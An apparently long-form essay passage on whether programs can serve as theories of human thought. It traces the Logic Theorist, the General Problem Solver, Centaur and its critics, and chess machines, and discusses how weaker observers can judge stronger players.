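### A faster program with no theory of thought

By the summer of 1958, the logician Hao Wang had written a rival program and had it running on an IBM computer. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), he reports that it proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, with most of that time spent reading in the problems and printing the proofs. It proved the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters in about 37 minutes.

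Wang's method came from mathematical logic and took nothing from the study of people. It looks for a way the statement could be false. Theorem 2.45 is "if not (P or Q), then not P". For this to be false, "not (P or Q)" would have to be true and "not P" false. Then P would be true, but "P or Q" would be false, so P would also be false. That is impossible, so the theorem holds. The program removes the "nots", "ors" and other connectives one at a time until only letters are left, then checks whether the same letter has to be both true and false. On every problem of this kind, the program eventually finishes with either a proof or a counterexample.

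The Logic Theorist had spent 12 minutes on this theorem, and Wang's program took about 3 seconds. His computer was faster, but not 240 times faster. Wang complained that Newell and colleagues had shown heuristics to be superior only by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm.

In terms of the odds formula, Newell and colleagues had put the probability of finding the proofs *without* humanlike processes close to zero because they could not think of another way to find them. The commission in Berlin had reasoned the same way about tricks. After Wang's result, the number of theorems a program could prove was almost no evidence about how people prove theorems. The result also refuted the belief that a practical program would have to work like a person, at least for this kind of logic.

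Simon later said that critics who called the Logic Theorist primitive had missed its purpose, which was to study the mind. That is a fair reply about the purpose, but making it means giving up the first item of evidence, which the authors considered the most important. The other evidence is better. The Logic Theorist's success depended heavily on the order of the problems, and it benefited from hints, as people do. Wang's program took each theorem apart from scratch, so neither the order nor hints would have affected it. These effects are only weak evidence that the Logic Theorist is a good model of people, since any program that builds on its earlier results will show them.

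### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, kept its method of solving problems separate from its knowledge of any particular kind of problem. The method was means-ends analysis. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for a permitted step that reduces differences of that kind. If it couldn't take the step yet, making the step possible became a new goal, which it worked towards in the same way.

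One problem it worked on was to turn R·(−P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R, where · means "and", ∨ means "or", − means "not" and ⊃ means "if … then". It proceeded roughly as follows.

1. The two halves of the expression are in the wrong order. One rule allows the program to swap the two sides of an "and" or an "or", which gives (−P ⊃ Q)·R.
2. The right-hand halves now match, but on the left the program has an "if … then" and wants an "or". It considers a rule that exchanges "and" for "or". That rule doesn't apply to an "if … then", and getting rid of the "if … then" so that it would apply is no easier than the goal it already has, so the program gives up on this rule.
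3. Another rule turns "if A, then B" into "not A, or B". Here A is "not P", and "not not P" is simply P, so the result is (P ∨ Q)·R.
4. The letters on the left are in the wrong order. The swapping rule gives (Q ∨ P)·R, which is the target.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* prints the program's record of this problem, which lists sixteen goals. The record includes the rule that led nowhere, which Newell and Simon considered the most useful part. A record of goals and dead ends can be compared with a record of a person's attempts, whereas a finished proof doesn't show how somebody found it.

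They got the human record by asking students to think aloud. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, define the analysis of such protocols as inferring the processes a person uses from what he says while solving a problem, and describe an attempt to get a computer to do it. What the student says is behaviour, just as circling an answer on a test is. Thinking aloud differs from introspection because the student isn't asked for a theory of his own mind. Newell and colleagues add that the machine is easier to study than the student, because a programmer can find out exactly how its printed record corresponds to what went on inside it.

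In an example Newell and Simon published in 1961, a student had to transform a somewhat harder expression. He first considered dropping half of it, which one rule allowed, but saw that he would lose a letter he needed. The General Problem Solver tried dropping each half and rejected both options for the same reason. Both then began removing the "if … thens", but the student worked on both halves of the expression at once, while the program took them one at a time. The student later remarked that he should have removed them from only one half. The program had no way to review its work like that.

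This is much more detailed evidence about mechanism than a count of theorems. A program could easily solve the problem without considering the same wrong turn, so P(behaviour | some other process) is a good deal lower. But the test isn't entirely independent, because Newell and Simon had taken many of the program's basic mechanisms from protocols like this one. A program's resemblance to the people it was modelled on is weaker evidence than a resemblance to new people. Somebody also still has to decide which differences between the two records matter.

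More than thirty years later, the psychologist John Anderson (1993) thought that problem solving organises human thought, mainly through means-ends analysis, but that neglect of learning had held back research in this tradition. The General Problem Solver could solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which one moves a stack of discs between pegs, but larger problems had too many possibilities for it to handle.

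### Programs as experiments

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of statements about them. He also announced that there were now machines that think, learn and create. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to apply such words to machines without explaining them. Newell and Simon answered that they meant exactly what people mean when they apply the words to human behaviour, which is a plain statement of the behavioural criterion.

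Psychologists were slow to agree, even in Simon's own department. Gigerenzer and Goldstein think this was partly because few psychologists used computers until the late 1970s, and Simon found that convincing. They also argue that he got the idea from the computer rather than from data about people. He largely accepted this, but objected when they called "mind as computer" a metaphor, because he considered the programs theories in the same sense as the equations of physics.

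Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, call each new program an experiment that "poses a question to nature". If a theorem prover has too many possibilities to search, the experimenter can find out why by running it a few times and reading its code, without testing a hundred copies. Pfungst lacked this advantage because he could only vary what went on around the horse.

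Twenty years of such experiments led them to hypothesize that a "physical symbol system" has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. In such a system, symbols are physical patterns that combine into expressions, and the system has processes that create, change and destroy these expressions. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on it. The system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates one of the system's own processes and the system can carry out that process. Any general-purpose computer comes close to meeting the definition.

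"Sufficient" means that any such system that is large enough can be organised to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent will turn out, when analysed, to be such a system. They support the first claim with the growing list of tasks that programs could do and the second with programs that model human thought. They also point out that behaviourists and other psychologists had produced no rival theory as specific as a program.

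One program that falls short doesn't refute the sufficiency claim, because a program organised differently might succeed. The necessity claim is bolder, because one intelligent system of another kind would refute it. The lack of rivals is no stronger an argument here than it was in 1958, when a rival appeared within months.

A language model is an awkward case for the hypothesis. It runs on a general-purpose computer, which is a symbol system, so if the model is intelligent, that seems to support the claim of sufficiency. But its programmers trained a network of numbers and did not write expressions for "goal" or "difference" into it. Whether that network counts as a symbol system depends on what analysis finds in it and on the level of the analysis. If running on a computer were enough to make it one, the hypothesis would imply very little about how thinking is organised, which was the part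 Newell and Simon cared about.

Newell and Simon also say that having a problem means having a test that recognises a solution and a way of generating candidates to test. This answers a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how anybody can look for something he doesn't know, since he would not recognise it if he found it. Recognising a solution is a different ability from producing one, and a chess player can recognise checkmate without knowing how to bring it about. Most of the work in Newell and Simon's programs goes into finding a solution in limited time, and a good heuristic helps partly by ruling out places to look.

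### Can behaviour show what the mind's symbols are like?

Anderson argued in 1978 that even if a program matches people in its answers, mistakes and dead ends, we cannot tell from this what form the information takes inside people's heads. Psychologists were then debating whether people imagine a shape using something like an inner picture or something more like a list of statements about it.

Take any theory with three parts. An encoding E turns a stimulus s into an internal representation, a process T works on the representation, and a decoding D turns the result into a response:

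response = D(T(E(s)))

Let f be any one-to-one translation from this kind of representation into another, say from pictures into lists, with inverse f⁻¹. A second theory encodes the stimulus as f(E(s)). Its process applies f⁻¹, then T, then f, and its decoding applies f⁻¹, then D. The translations cancel, so the second theory gives the same response as the first to every stimulus. Behaviour tests a representation together with the processes that use it, since a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

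Response times can fail to distinguish between theories of how people think. People take longer to say whether two drawings show the same object when one has been turned further. This fits the theory that the mind steadily rotates a picture, but the theory that it updates a list of coordinates a few degrees at a time fits equally well.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions. One of the fallacies he lists is the assumption that a one-to-one translation always connects the states of two rival theories. If pictures contain details that the lists leave out, a picture cannot be recovered from its list, and the two theories can make different predictions. Other critics objected that a theory that translates back and forth at every step should be slower or need more memory than one that does not, unless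 its defender makes further assumptions to hide the difference.

These replies seem right to me if they mean that behaviour often helps settle the matter, but too strong if they mean that it always does.

Anderson's construction guarantees that a mimic exists, but not that it is plausible, much as Block's table is logically possible but could never be built. Anderson thought that simplicity and evidence from the brain could help decide between theories that predict the same behaviour.

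### Marr on theories and programs that cope

In 1977 David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a different doubt about programs as theories. For some problems, he thought, one can say exactly what has to be computed and why before looking for a method of computing it. He called this a Type 1 theory. Addition, for example, is a function of two numbers that a person, an abacus and a computer can all compute by different methods. Someone could know how the beads of an abacus move without knowing that it adds.

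Other problems may not divide in this way. *David Marr on two types of information-processing problems* quotes Marr's description of a Type 2 theory, where a great many processes act at once and their interaction is "its own simplest description", so no shorter account is possible. His example was protein folding.

The danger for artificial intelligence is that a program's success doesn't show which type of problem it has solved. If a program handles a problem with many small rules, the problem may really be of Type 2, or it may have a clean theory that the programmer has missed. Marr advised researchers to concentrate for the time being on problems that probably had Type 1 solutions.

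The Logic Theorist illustrates the point, although its subject was logic, not vision. Whitehead and Russell had defined a proof, so it was clear what the program had to compute. Wang started from what logicians knew about that problem and wrote a much better program. But a theory of logic doesn't explain why students find one proof harder than another. Explaining that requires an account of the method students use, so Newell and Simon's kind of theory is still needed once Marr's kind is complete.

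### Lighthill's bridge

In 1973 the British Science Research Council published a report on artificial intelligence that it had commissioned from the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He divided the field into parts A, B and C. A was advanced automation, which built machines for practical jobs. C was the use of computers to study the brain and behaviour. B was the building of robots and general-purpose programs, and was supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill thought that A and C were respectable, if disappointing so far, and that A would drift towards engineering and C towards psychology and biology. He saw little to justify B. Programs that did well on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities exploded, and those that succeeded relied on knowledge that people had put in for that particular job.

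Lighthill's argument directly contradicts the idea that one program can be both a theory of thought and a capable machine. If he was right, people who wanted capable machines and people who wanted to understand human thought would pursue separate work, and research that fell between the two would help neither group.

The council printed replies along with the report. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that B was a subject in its own right, basic research into how intelligence is possible, and that the other two would draw on it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought the field's chief value was what it could contribute to psychology. John McCarthy, reviewing the report the following year, said that Lighthill had overlooked the study of problem solving itself, which doesn't depend on applications or on how animals do it. He also pointed out that researchers had known about the explosion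 of possibilities from the start, and that heuristics were their response to it.

Lighthill was largely right about the programs of his day, and right that automation and psychology could develop separately. Wang's program was already an example, and chess machines later became very capable without a theory of human thought. He was less convincing when he inferred that there was nothing general to find. The failure of some general methods by 1973 was weak evidence about all of them, and language models are general-purpose programs that fit none of the categories he considered promising.

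### Centaur

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues (2025) tried to join the two again, this time starting from a capable machine. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*, they took Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3.1, and trained it further to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They called the result Centaur.

They first collected a dataset, Psych-101, with more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments on topics such as gambling, memory, learning and exploration. They wrote out each participant's session in plain English, from the instructions to the last trial, and marked the choices. They then trained the model to predict only the marked words, leaving Llama's own parameters unchanged and training additional ones, about 0.15% as many. Centaur's information about language and the world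 therefore comes from Llama, and training on the experiments only adjusted how that information is used.

To test Centaur, they held back a tenth of the participants and measured the probability it gave to each choice these people made. The score is the average of −ln(probability), so lower is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0.

| Model | Average score per choice | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
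|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

The last column is e raised to minus the score, which is a kind of average. The specialised models are psychologists' theories of particular kinds of task, such as prospect theory for gambles. Centaur beat them in nearly every experiment. Small gains per choice compound, so over 100 choices Centaur would assign the observed sequence a probability about e¹², or 160,000, times as high as the specialised models would.

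Predicting how new people will do a familiar task is a fairly easy test, so Binz and colleagues also tried less familiar tasks. Centaur had trained on a game in which people choose between spaceships that usually lead to particular planets, where they may find treasure. It still did better than its rivals when the story was changed to involve magic carpets. It also handled a gambling task with three options, after training only on a version with two, and questions in logical reasoning, a subject missing from Psych-101. These results make it unlikely that Centaur had merely memorised the tasks, although the carpet story is not very different from the original game because it has the same underlying structure.

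The brain comparison used scans of people playing a version of the spaceship game. The researchers recorded Centaur's internal states, the numbers it computes as it runs, while it processed the same trials, and fitted a linear formula to predict brain activity from them. Centaur's states predicted the activity better than Llama's did, although neither model had trained on brain data. Anderson had hoped this sort of evidence would help, but it helps only partly. A good linear fit shows that Centaur's states carry information related to what the brain is doing, but not that Centaur and the brain use that information in the same way.

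### What Centaur's predictions are evidence of

Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur was responding to the tasks at all. They removed the instructions, removed nearly everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with a command to pick the same letter every time. Someone who understood that command would obey it. Centaur kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions, and in some tasks it still beat the specialised models.

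This could happen because Centaur sees a participant's earlier choices, and people tend to repeat themselves. Someone who has pressed J six times in a row will quite likely press it again, whatever the game is about. If Centaur relies on this pattern, part of its score comes from a shortcut. But in Liu and Ding's own results, Centaur generally did best with the original instructions, so it does make some use of them. The misleading command is also a slightly unfair test, because Centaur was trained to predict experimental participants, not to follow commands.

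Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that when Centaur is scored, it sees what the person actually did before each prediction, which keeps its predictions close to the person's behaviour. When Centaur simulates a participant, it has to build on its own earlier choices instead. Binz and colleagues had run some simulations of this kind and found behaviour much like people's, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's behaviour departed systematically from human data when it had to produce whole sessions. They conclude that Centaur predicts well but can't yet stand in for human participants.

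Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticised Centaur in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025). They gave it tasks on which people have well-known limits. It recalled lists of up to 256 digits, where most people manage about seven, and produced reaction times of a thousandth of a second. The digits are still in the model's input when it has to repeat them, while a person has to remember them. Centaur can therefore match people's choices in an experiment without having the limits that shape those choices.

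A further objection, which would apply even if Centaur passed all these tests, is that a model can predict without explaining. Someone with good tide tables can say when the harbour will fill, but may not know that the moon affects the tides. Binz and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step.

They also show how this might work in one case. In an experiment by other researchers, people chose the better of two products from the ratings of several experts, some more reliable than others. From the data, a second language model generated the explanation that people choose the product with more favourable ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model, then searched for choices that Centaur predicted and the formal model did not. In many of these, people had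 followed the most reliable expert even when the other product had more favourable ratings. So they replaced the strict rule with one that weighs the two considerations together. The new model, which fits on one line, predicted the choices about as well as Centaur.

This is a good answer to the objection that a predictive model is useless for theory. Human choices are noisy, so when a researcher's theory fails to predict a choice, she can't tell whether the theory is wrong or the person was erratic. If Centaur predicts the choice, it followed some pattern that a theory should explain. But in this case the explanation is the new one-line model, which people can read, and Centaur was a tool for finding it. One small example also doesn't show that the method would work for tasks where nobody can think of a short rule.

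In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues had already argued against expecting theories from trained systems. They want researchers to use the mathematics of computation to work out what a mind could and could not compute, and they reject the idea that building something humanlike would by itself explain human thought. They also offer a proof that learning to behave like a human from examples is intractable, even if the learner has to do only slightly better than chance. By intractable they mean that the resources needed grow faster than any polynomial as situations get more complex. If so, any system we can train in practice will be a poor copy of people, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a theory of them.

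Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof lets the examples follow any pattern, including patterns designed to defeat a learner. Real human behaviour has a good deal of structure, and particular learning systems may suit it. The reply seems correct, so the theorem doesn't show that Centaur must fail. The less formal half of their argument still holds, because even with a perfect copy of a person, we wouldn't know how the person produces the behaviour.

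### Legible and weak, or strong and hard to read

Newell and Simon could point to the line of their program that made it abandon a rule, and could predict what would happen without that line. A student could learn the program's method and use it on paper. But the program solved only small problems. Centaur covers 160 experiments and predicts the behaviour of new people better than theories that specialists had spent decades on, but no one can tell from its 70 billion parameters why it makes a given prediction. Existing methods for studying the inside of such models may change this.

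Gigerenzer and Goldstein think a legible theory isn't necessarily a weak one. In their view, programs based on human heuristics lose to machine learning in stable, well-defined problems such as chess, but can match it where the situation keeps changing. Their best example is Google Flu Trends, which forecast flu-related visits to doctors from an analysis of 50 million search terms. A rule that used only the most recent figure did substantially better. Advocates chose these examples, and a rule for forecasting flu is much narrower than a theory of thought, but the examples show that a more complicated model doesn't always predict better.

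Marr's distinction suggests another reason for the contrast. Much of human thinking may be of Type 2, meaning that its simplest full description is about as complicated as the thinking itself. Protein folding was Marr's own example, and later work supports it to some extent. The neural network AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well, but it did not come with a short theory of folding. If human choice is similar, a readable theory will always leave some of it out, and Centaur's lead over the specialised models may partly reflect how much. The experiment with the expert ratings is evidence against this idea, since one line was enough there. Researchers could find out how common such cases are by repeating the exercise on the other experiments in Psych-101.

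## Chess machines: judging and predicting a player stronger than oneself

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Its engineers mainly wanted to win, whereas Newell and Simon had written programs to model human thought. The engineers couldn't have beaten Kasparov themselves and couldn't reliably predict Deep Blue's next move, but they had good reason to think it was strong.

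### The argument from prediction

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* argues that anyone who plays chess worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves. If you could tell, in any position, exactly which move Deep Blue would make, you could make that move yourself and play as well as Deep Blue. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write something like the story of the first person with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

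"Knowledge of intelligence" here means the ability to predict intelligent action, not a theory of how intelligence arises. The argument seems sound to me in that sense, but it covers less than it appears to.

Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move in time could play as well as it did, because moving a chess piece takes no skill once you know where to put it. Tennis is different, since someone who could predict a champion's every serve still couldn't serve like her. With a copy of the program, a patient person could in principle work out Deep Blue's moves on paper, like the operator of Turing's paper machine. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working at one position a minute would need some 380 years to reproduce one second of its work. With a second, identical computer, the same person could predict the moves in time and play as well as Deep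 Blue without learning or understanding any chess.

A player as good as Deep Blue might still predict its moves quite badly, because two players of equal strength often prefer different moves.

A weak player can also have many weaker kinds of knowledge. A commentator can often explain a strong move after seeing it, though he would never have found it. A weak player might also predict Deep Blue statistically, guessing nine moves in ten correctly because many are obvious, such as taking back a piece. But if she played her guesses, she would match Deep Blue for forty moves in a row only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰), and one bad move can lose a game. Arbital adds an exception for very simple, closed games such as noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn the best play, so no machine can be unpredictable by being better.

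### What a belief in Kasparov's skill predicts

If you can't predict a strong player's moves, it is not obvious what you are predicting when you call him strong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, raises this problem in Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky believes Kasparov is better, but he is too weak a player to tell their styles apart. In any position, he would guess the same move for both, the one that looks best to him.

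He answers that the belief predicts the outcome. Someone who holds it should give a high probability to the huge class of final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a low one to draws and wins for Mr. G. A loss for Kasparov would be evidence against the belief. It provides almost no information about which moves Kasparov will make.

Yudkowsky compares predicting a stronger chess player to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. You can't predict whether your friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but you can predict that you will arrive, even if you don't know where in the city you started. You do need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads. In chess, we know the player's goal from the rules.

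Arbital shows that no forecast of single moves contains this knowledge of outcomes. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next. If you know nothing about chess, you could give each of 20 legal moves 5%, and you would be right about as often as you expected. Now imagine a player, RandomBlue, that picks moves at random according to your probabilities. On each turn, you assign the same probabilities to RandomBlue's move as to Deep Blue's. But you expect Deep Blue to beat you, while RandomBlue will soon lose its queen to a bad move.

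If RandomBlue plays a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably a blunder, whereas if Deep Blue plays one, it is probably good for a reason you missed, and your position is worse than you thought. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised the Go champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with its 37th move in the second game of their match. A viewer who couldn't evaluate the move but trusted AlphaGo's record would have been right to worry for Lee.

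This reasoning can also mislead. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver describes a strange rook move that Deep Blue made near the end of the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov. Kasparov won the game but took the move as a sign of very deep calculation. One of Deep Blue's engineers told Silver that a bug had made the machine pick the move at random. When we believe a player is stronger than us, we tend to excuse its mistakes, much as von Osten excused Hans's.

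A predictable outcome reached by unpredictable steps does not always indicate intelligence. You can predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20 degrees even if you don't know when it will switch the heating on. Kasparov's wins are better evidence of intelligence because capable opponents were trying to prevent them, and a fixed rule as simple as a thermostat's would have lost.

### How a weak player can know who is stronger

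A beginner who can't follow a grandmaster's game can still read the results. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the standard way of turning results into ratings. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as ½. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5 points a game. If A's rating is 400 higher, the exponent is −1 and A expects 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. If it is 800 higher, the exponent is −2 and A expects 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

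After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the actual score minus the expected score. If the constant is 20, a player gains about 18 points for beating someone rated 400 points higher and drops about 2 for losing to them.

The rating formula makes predictions that can be wrong, so the ratings do more than summarize old results. Each 400-point gap in rating multiplies the predicted ratio of two players' scores by ten. So if A outscores B ten to one, and B outscores C ten to one, A should outscore C a hundred to one, even if A and C have never met. Real results fit this only roughly.

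Game results can quickly give a spectator strong evidence that one player is better, even if the spectator understands none of the moves. Suppose the spectator thinks it equally likely that two players are equally strong or that the first is 400 points better. Leaving draws aside, each win by the first player multiplies the odds in favour of the 400-point gap by 0.91/0.5, or about 1.8. After ten straight wins, those odds are nearly 400 to 1.

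This works only if the score is clear and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the play. Checkmate settles a game even if every spectator thought the loser played better. In the imitation game the score consists of the judges' opinions, so it can't be used to correct them.

A rating also measures only the results of whatever chooses the moves. In Block's story, Jones plays two grandmasters by copying each one's moves against the other, so he always scores exactly one point from the two games, either by drawing both or by winning one and losing the other. His rating would approach theirs, although he may barely know the rules.

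### Judging without a scoreboard

Most behaviour that people call intelligent has no clear test of success like checkmate. Somebody has to judge whether an essay is good or a diagnosis careful, and that person may not be competent to do so.

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that the skills people need to do something well are often the same skills they need to judge it. Recognising a grammatical sentence, for example, takes the same knowledge as writing one. They tested Cornell University students in four studies. In the humour study, students rated thirty jokes, and Kruger and Dunning scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of seven professional comedians, having dropped an eighth whose ratings bore little relation to the others'. In each study, students also rated their own ability on a scale of 0 to 99, where 50 is average.

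| Subject | Students | Average rank of the bottom quarter | Where they ranked their own ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 |
| Logic puzzles with cards | 140 | 13 | 55 |

This pattern became famous as the Dunning–Kruger effect, but much of it may be a statistical artefact. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, illustrate the problem with a quiz that other researchers gave to 2,043 hospital visitors. The worst quarter got about 35% right and the best about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10. Subtracting the scores from the ratings makes the worst performers seem to overestimate themselves most, even though nobody had more insight into their own knowledge than anybody else.

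Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, explain the effect by random errors and the limits of the marking scale. A student who usually scores 95 out of 100 has little room to guess too high and plenty to guess too low, and the reverse holds near zero. Magnus and Peresetsky asked 665 students in Moscow to predict their marks in a statistics exam, and reproduced the Dunning–Kruger curve with a model of random errors and these limits. They conclude that the effect needs no psychological explanation. That goes a little too far, because their closest match to the curve assumes random errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, while the errors in the students' predictions had a standard deviation of only 13.

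A better test measures overconfidence separately from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) asked 151 students and graduates to complete patterns of shapes. They measured skill on one set of puzzles and self-judgement on another, so that luck on the first set couldn't create the effect, and asked people how sure they were of each answer in the second set. The weaker performers again overestimated their total scores more, but a lack of insight did not explain this. They were appropriately less confident than the strong performers, though they were worse at telling which of their answers were right.

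So the popular idea that incompetent people are especially sure of themselves is poorly supported, but the more modest claim that less skilled people are less able to judge quality holds up. The modest claim matters more here, and Kruger and Dunning also tested it on other people's work. Several weeks after the grammar test, they had 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top mark five classmates' papers. The top students' marks correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the bottom students' at 0.37. The statistical objections to the self-rankings don't explain this result, since nobody subtracted a score from a self-estimate. But it comes from only 36 people, and a correlation of 0.37 means that the weaker markers could still judge quality to some extent. After seeing the papers, the top students correctly raised their own rankings, while the bottom students did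 not lower theirs.

In the card study, some students were trained for ten minutes to solve the puzzles and then marked their own earlier answers. Those who had first scored in the bottom quarter judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for similar students without the training. This is good evidence that learning to do a task can teach people to judge it. The result may exaggerate how easily that happens, because the ten puzzles were of one kind and these students had got nearly all of them wrong, so a single insight could have shown them every mistake.

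The ability to do a task and the ability to judge it go together mainly where performance consists of making judgements, as it does in grammar, logic and much of what we ask of a language model. Kruger and Dunning don't claim that they always go together. A person can have one without the other when the task also takes strength or a steady hand. Basketball coaches can understand the game superbly and be unable to dunk, and most people know they would lose to Michael Jordan.

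### When checking is easier than producing

Even in purely intellectual work, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes only one multiplication. A person can therefore recognise that a much better mathematician's answer is correct, provided it comes in a form he can check.

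Machine-checked proofs extend this to research. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program can check whether each step follows from the axioms and definitions. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and many came with Lean proofs. A reader who couldn't have found such a proof, and can't follow it, can still have excellent grounds for believing it is valid. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs might contain errors, and readers need experts to judge those.

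Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what the paper's title claims. If a mistake in a definition means that no number can have a certain property, one can prove almost anything about "all numbers with the property", and the theorem will be correct but worthless. Lean also does not check whether a result is new or important, or whether the proof helps anyone see why the result is true. Mathematicians have to judge these things, so they again face the difficulty that Kruger and Dunning describe.

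A child can quickly verify a checkmate, but there is no similarly quick way to verify that a quiet opening move was the best one available. We can know that Deep Blue's play was strong overall without being able to say which moves made it strong.

### Strength with little theory of human thought

Deep Blue chose its moves by search. It considered its possible moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies and so on. It then scored the final positions with a formula and picked the move that left it best off if both sides played well. Special chips made the search fast enough to look many moves ahead. The formula contained a good deal of human chess knowledge, since engineers had tuned its thousands of adjustable features with the help of grandmasters. But Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and no one thought that Kasparov chose his moves that way.

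DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, was given even less human chess knowledge. Its programmers supplied the rules, a neural network and a search procedure. The network took in a position and estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. The search used these estimates to decide which lines to explore. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, adjusting the network to better match the moves the search selected and the results of the games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Counting draws as half points, it scored 57%, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, against some 60 million for Stockfish, so its advantage lay in choosing which positions to examine.

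In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power, above all search and learning, do much better in the long run than programs built on researchers' own understanding of a subject. Researchers keep trying to build in that understanding, which is satisfying and helps for a while. He called the lesson bitter because their understanding of how people think contributed so little. His main examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

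The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the successful systems still depend on human ingenuity, only applied in a different place. People designed image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture, and a network without this feature would need far more computation to learn it. He also objected that computing power can't keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

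Both seem right, but about different kinds of knowledge. Deep Blue and AlphaZero are strong evidence that one can build a superb chess player with little theory of how people play. But their builders knew a great deal about the problem, including how to search a tree of moves and how to learn from the results of games. Wang's logic program likewise drew on knowledge of logic rather than of students. A theory of intelligence did help here, though it was mostly a theory of what the game demands.

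AlphaZero also learned some of the human chess knowledge that its makers had left out. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts had emerged in the network's internal states during training, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This is some evidence that those concepts reflect the game itself and not only how people think about it.

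### Taking the word back

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might be bored by chess. In 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Researchers in artificial intelligence often complain that people change their minds in this way, deciding that a task never took intelligence as soon as a machine can do it.

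The complaint is partly fair. Turing predicted in 1948 that we would be less inclined to see intelligence in a process once we could explain it, and this tendency is a fact about us more than about the machine. Someone who withdraws the word "intelligent" after every success, no matter what the machine does or how it does it, is no longer responding to evidence.

People were partly reasonable to change their minds about whether playing chess well shows intelligence. People who play chess very well also reason, plan and learn in other ways, so they naturally treated chess as a sign of general ability. Nobody had met a world-class player without that ability until Deep Blue, which could only play chess. A machine's victory at chess then became much weaker evidence of general intelligence, though a child's progress at chess remained about as informative as before.

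Hofstadter's conclusion was still too strong. Deep Blue showed that chess doesn't require human-like thought, but it doesn't follow that Kasparov wasn't thinking or that Deep Blue had no intelligence at all. Someone may reasonably use "intelligence" to mean skill in a single field. Critics can avoid the charge of changing their standards after the fact by saying in advance which success would change their minds and what sort of method would disqualify it.

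### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If AlphaZero encodes chess knowledge that no person has, people might be able to learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach such knowledge to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

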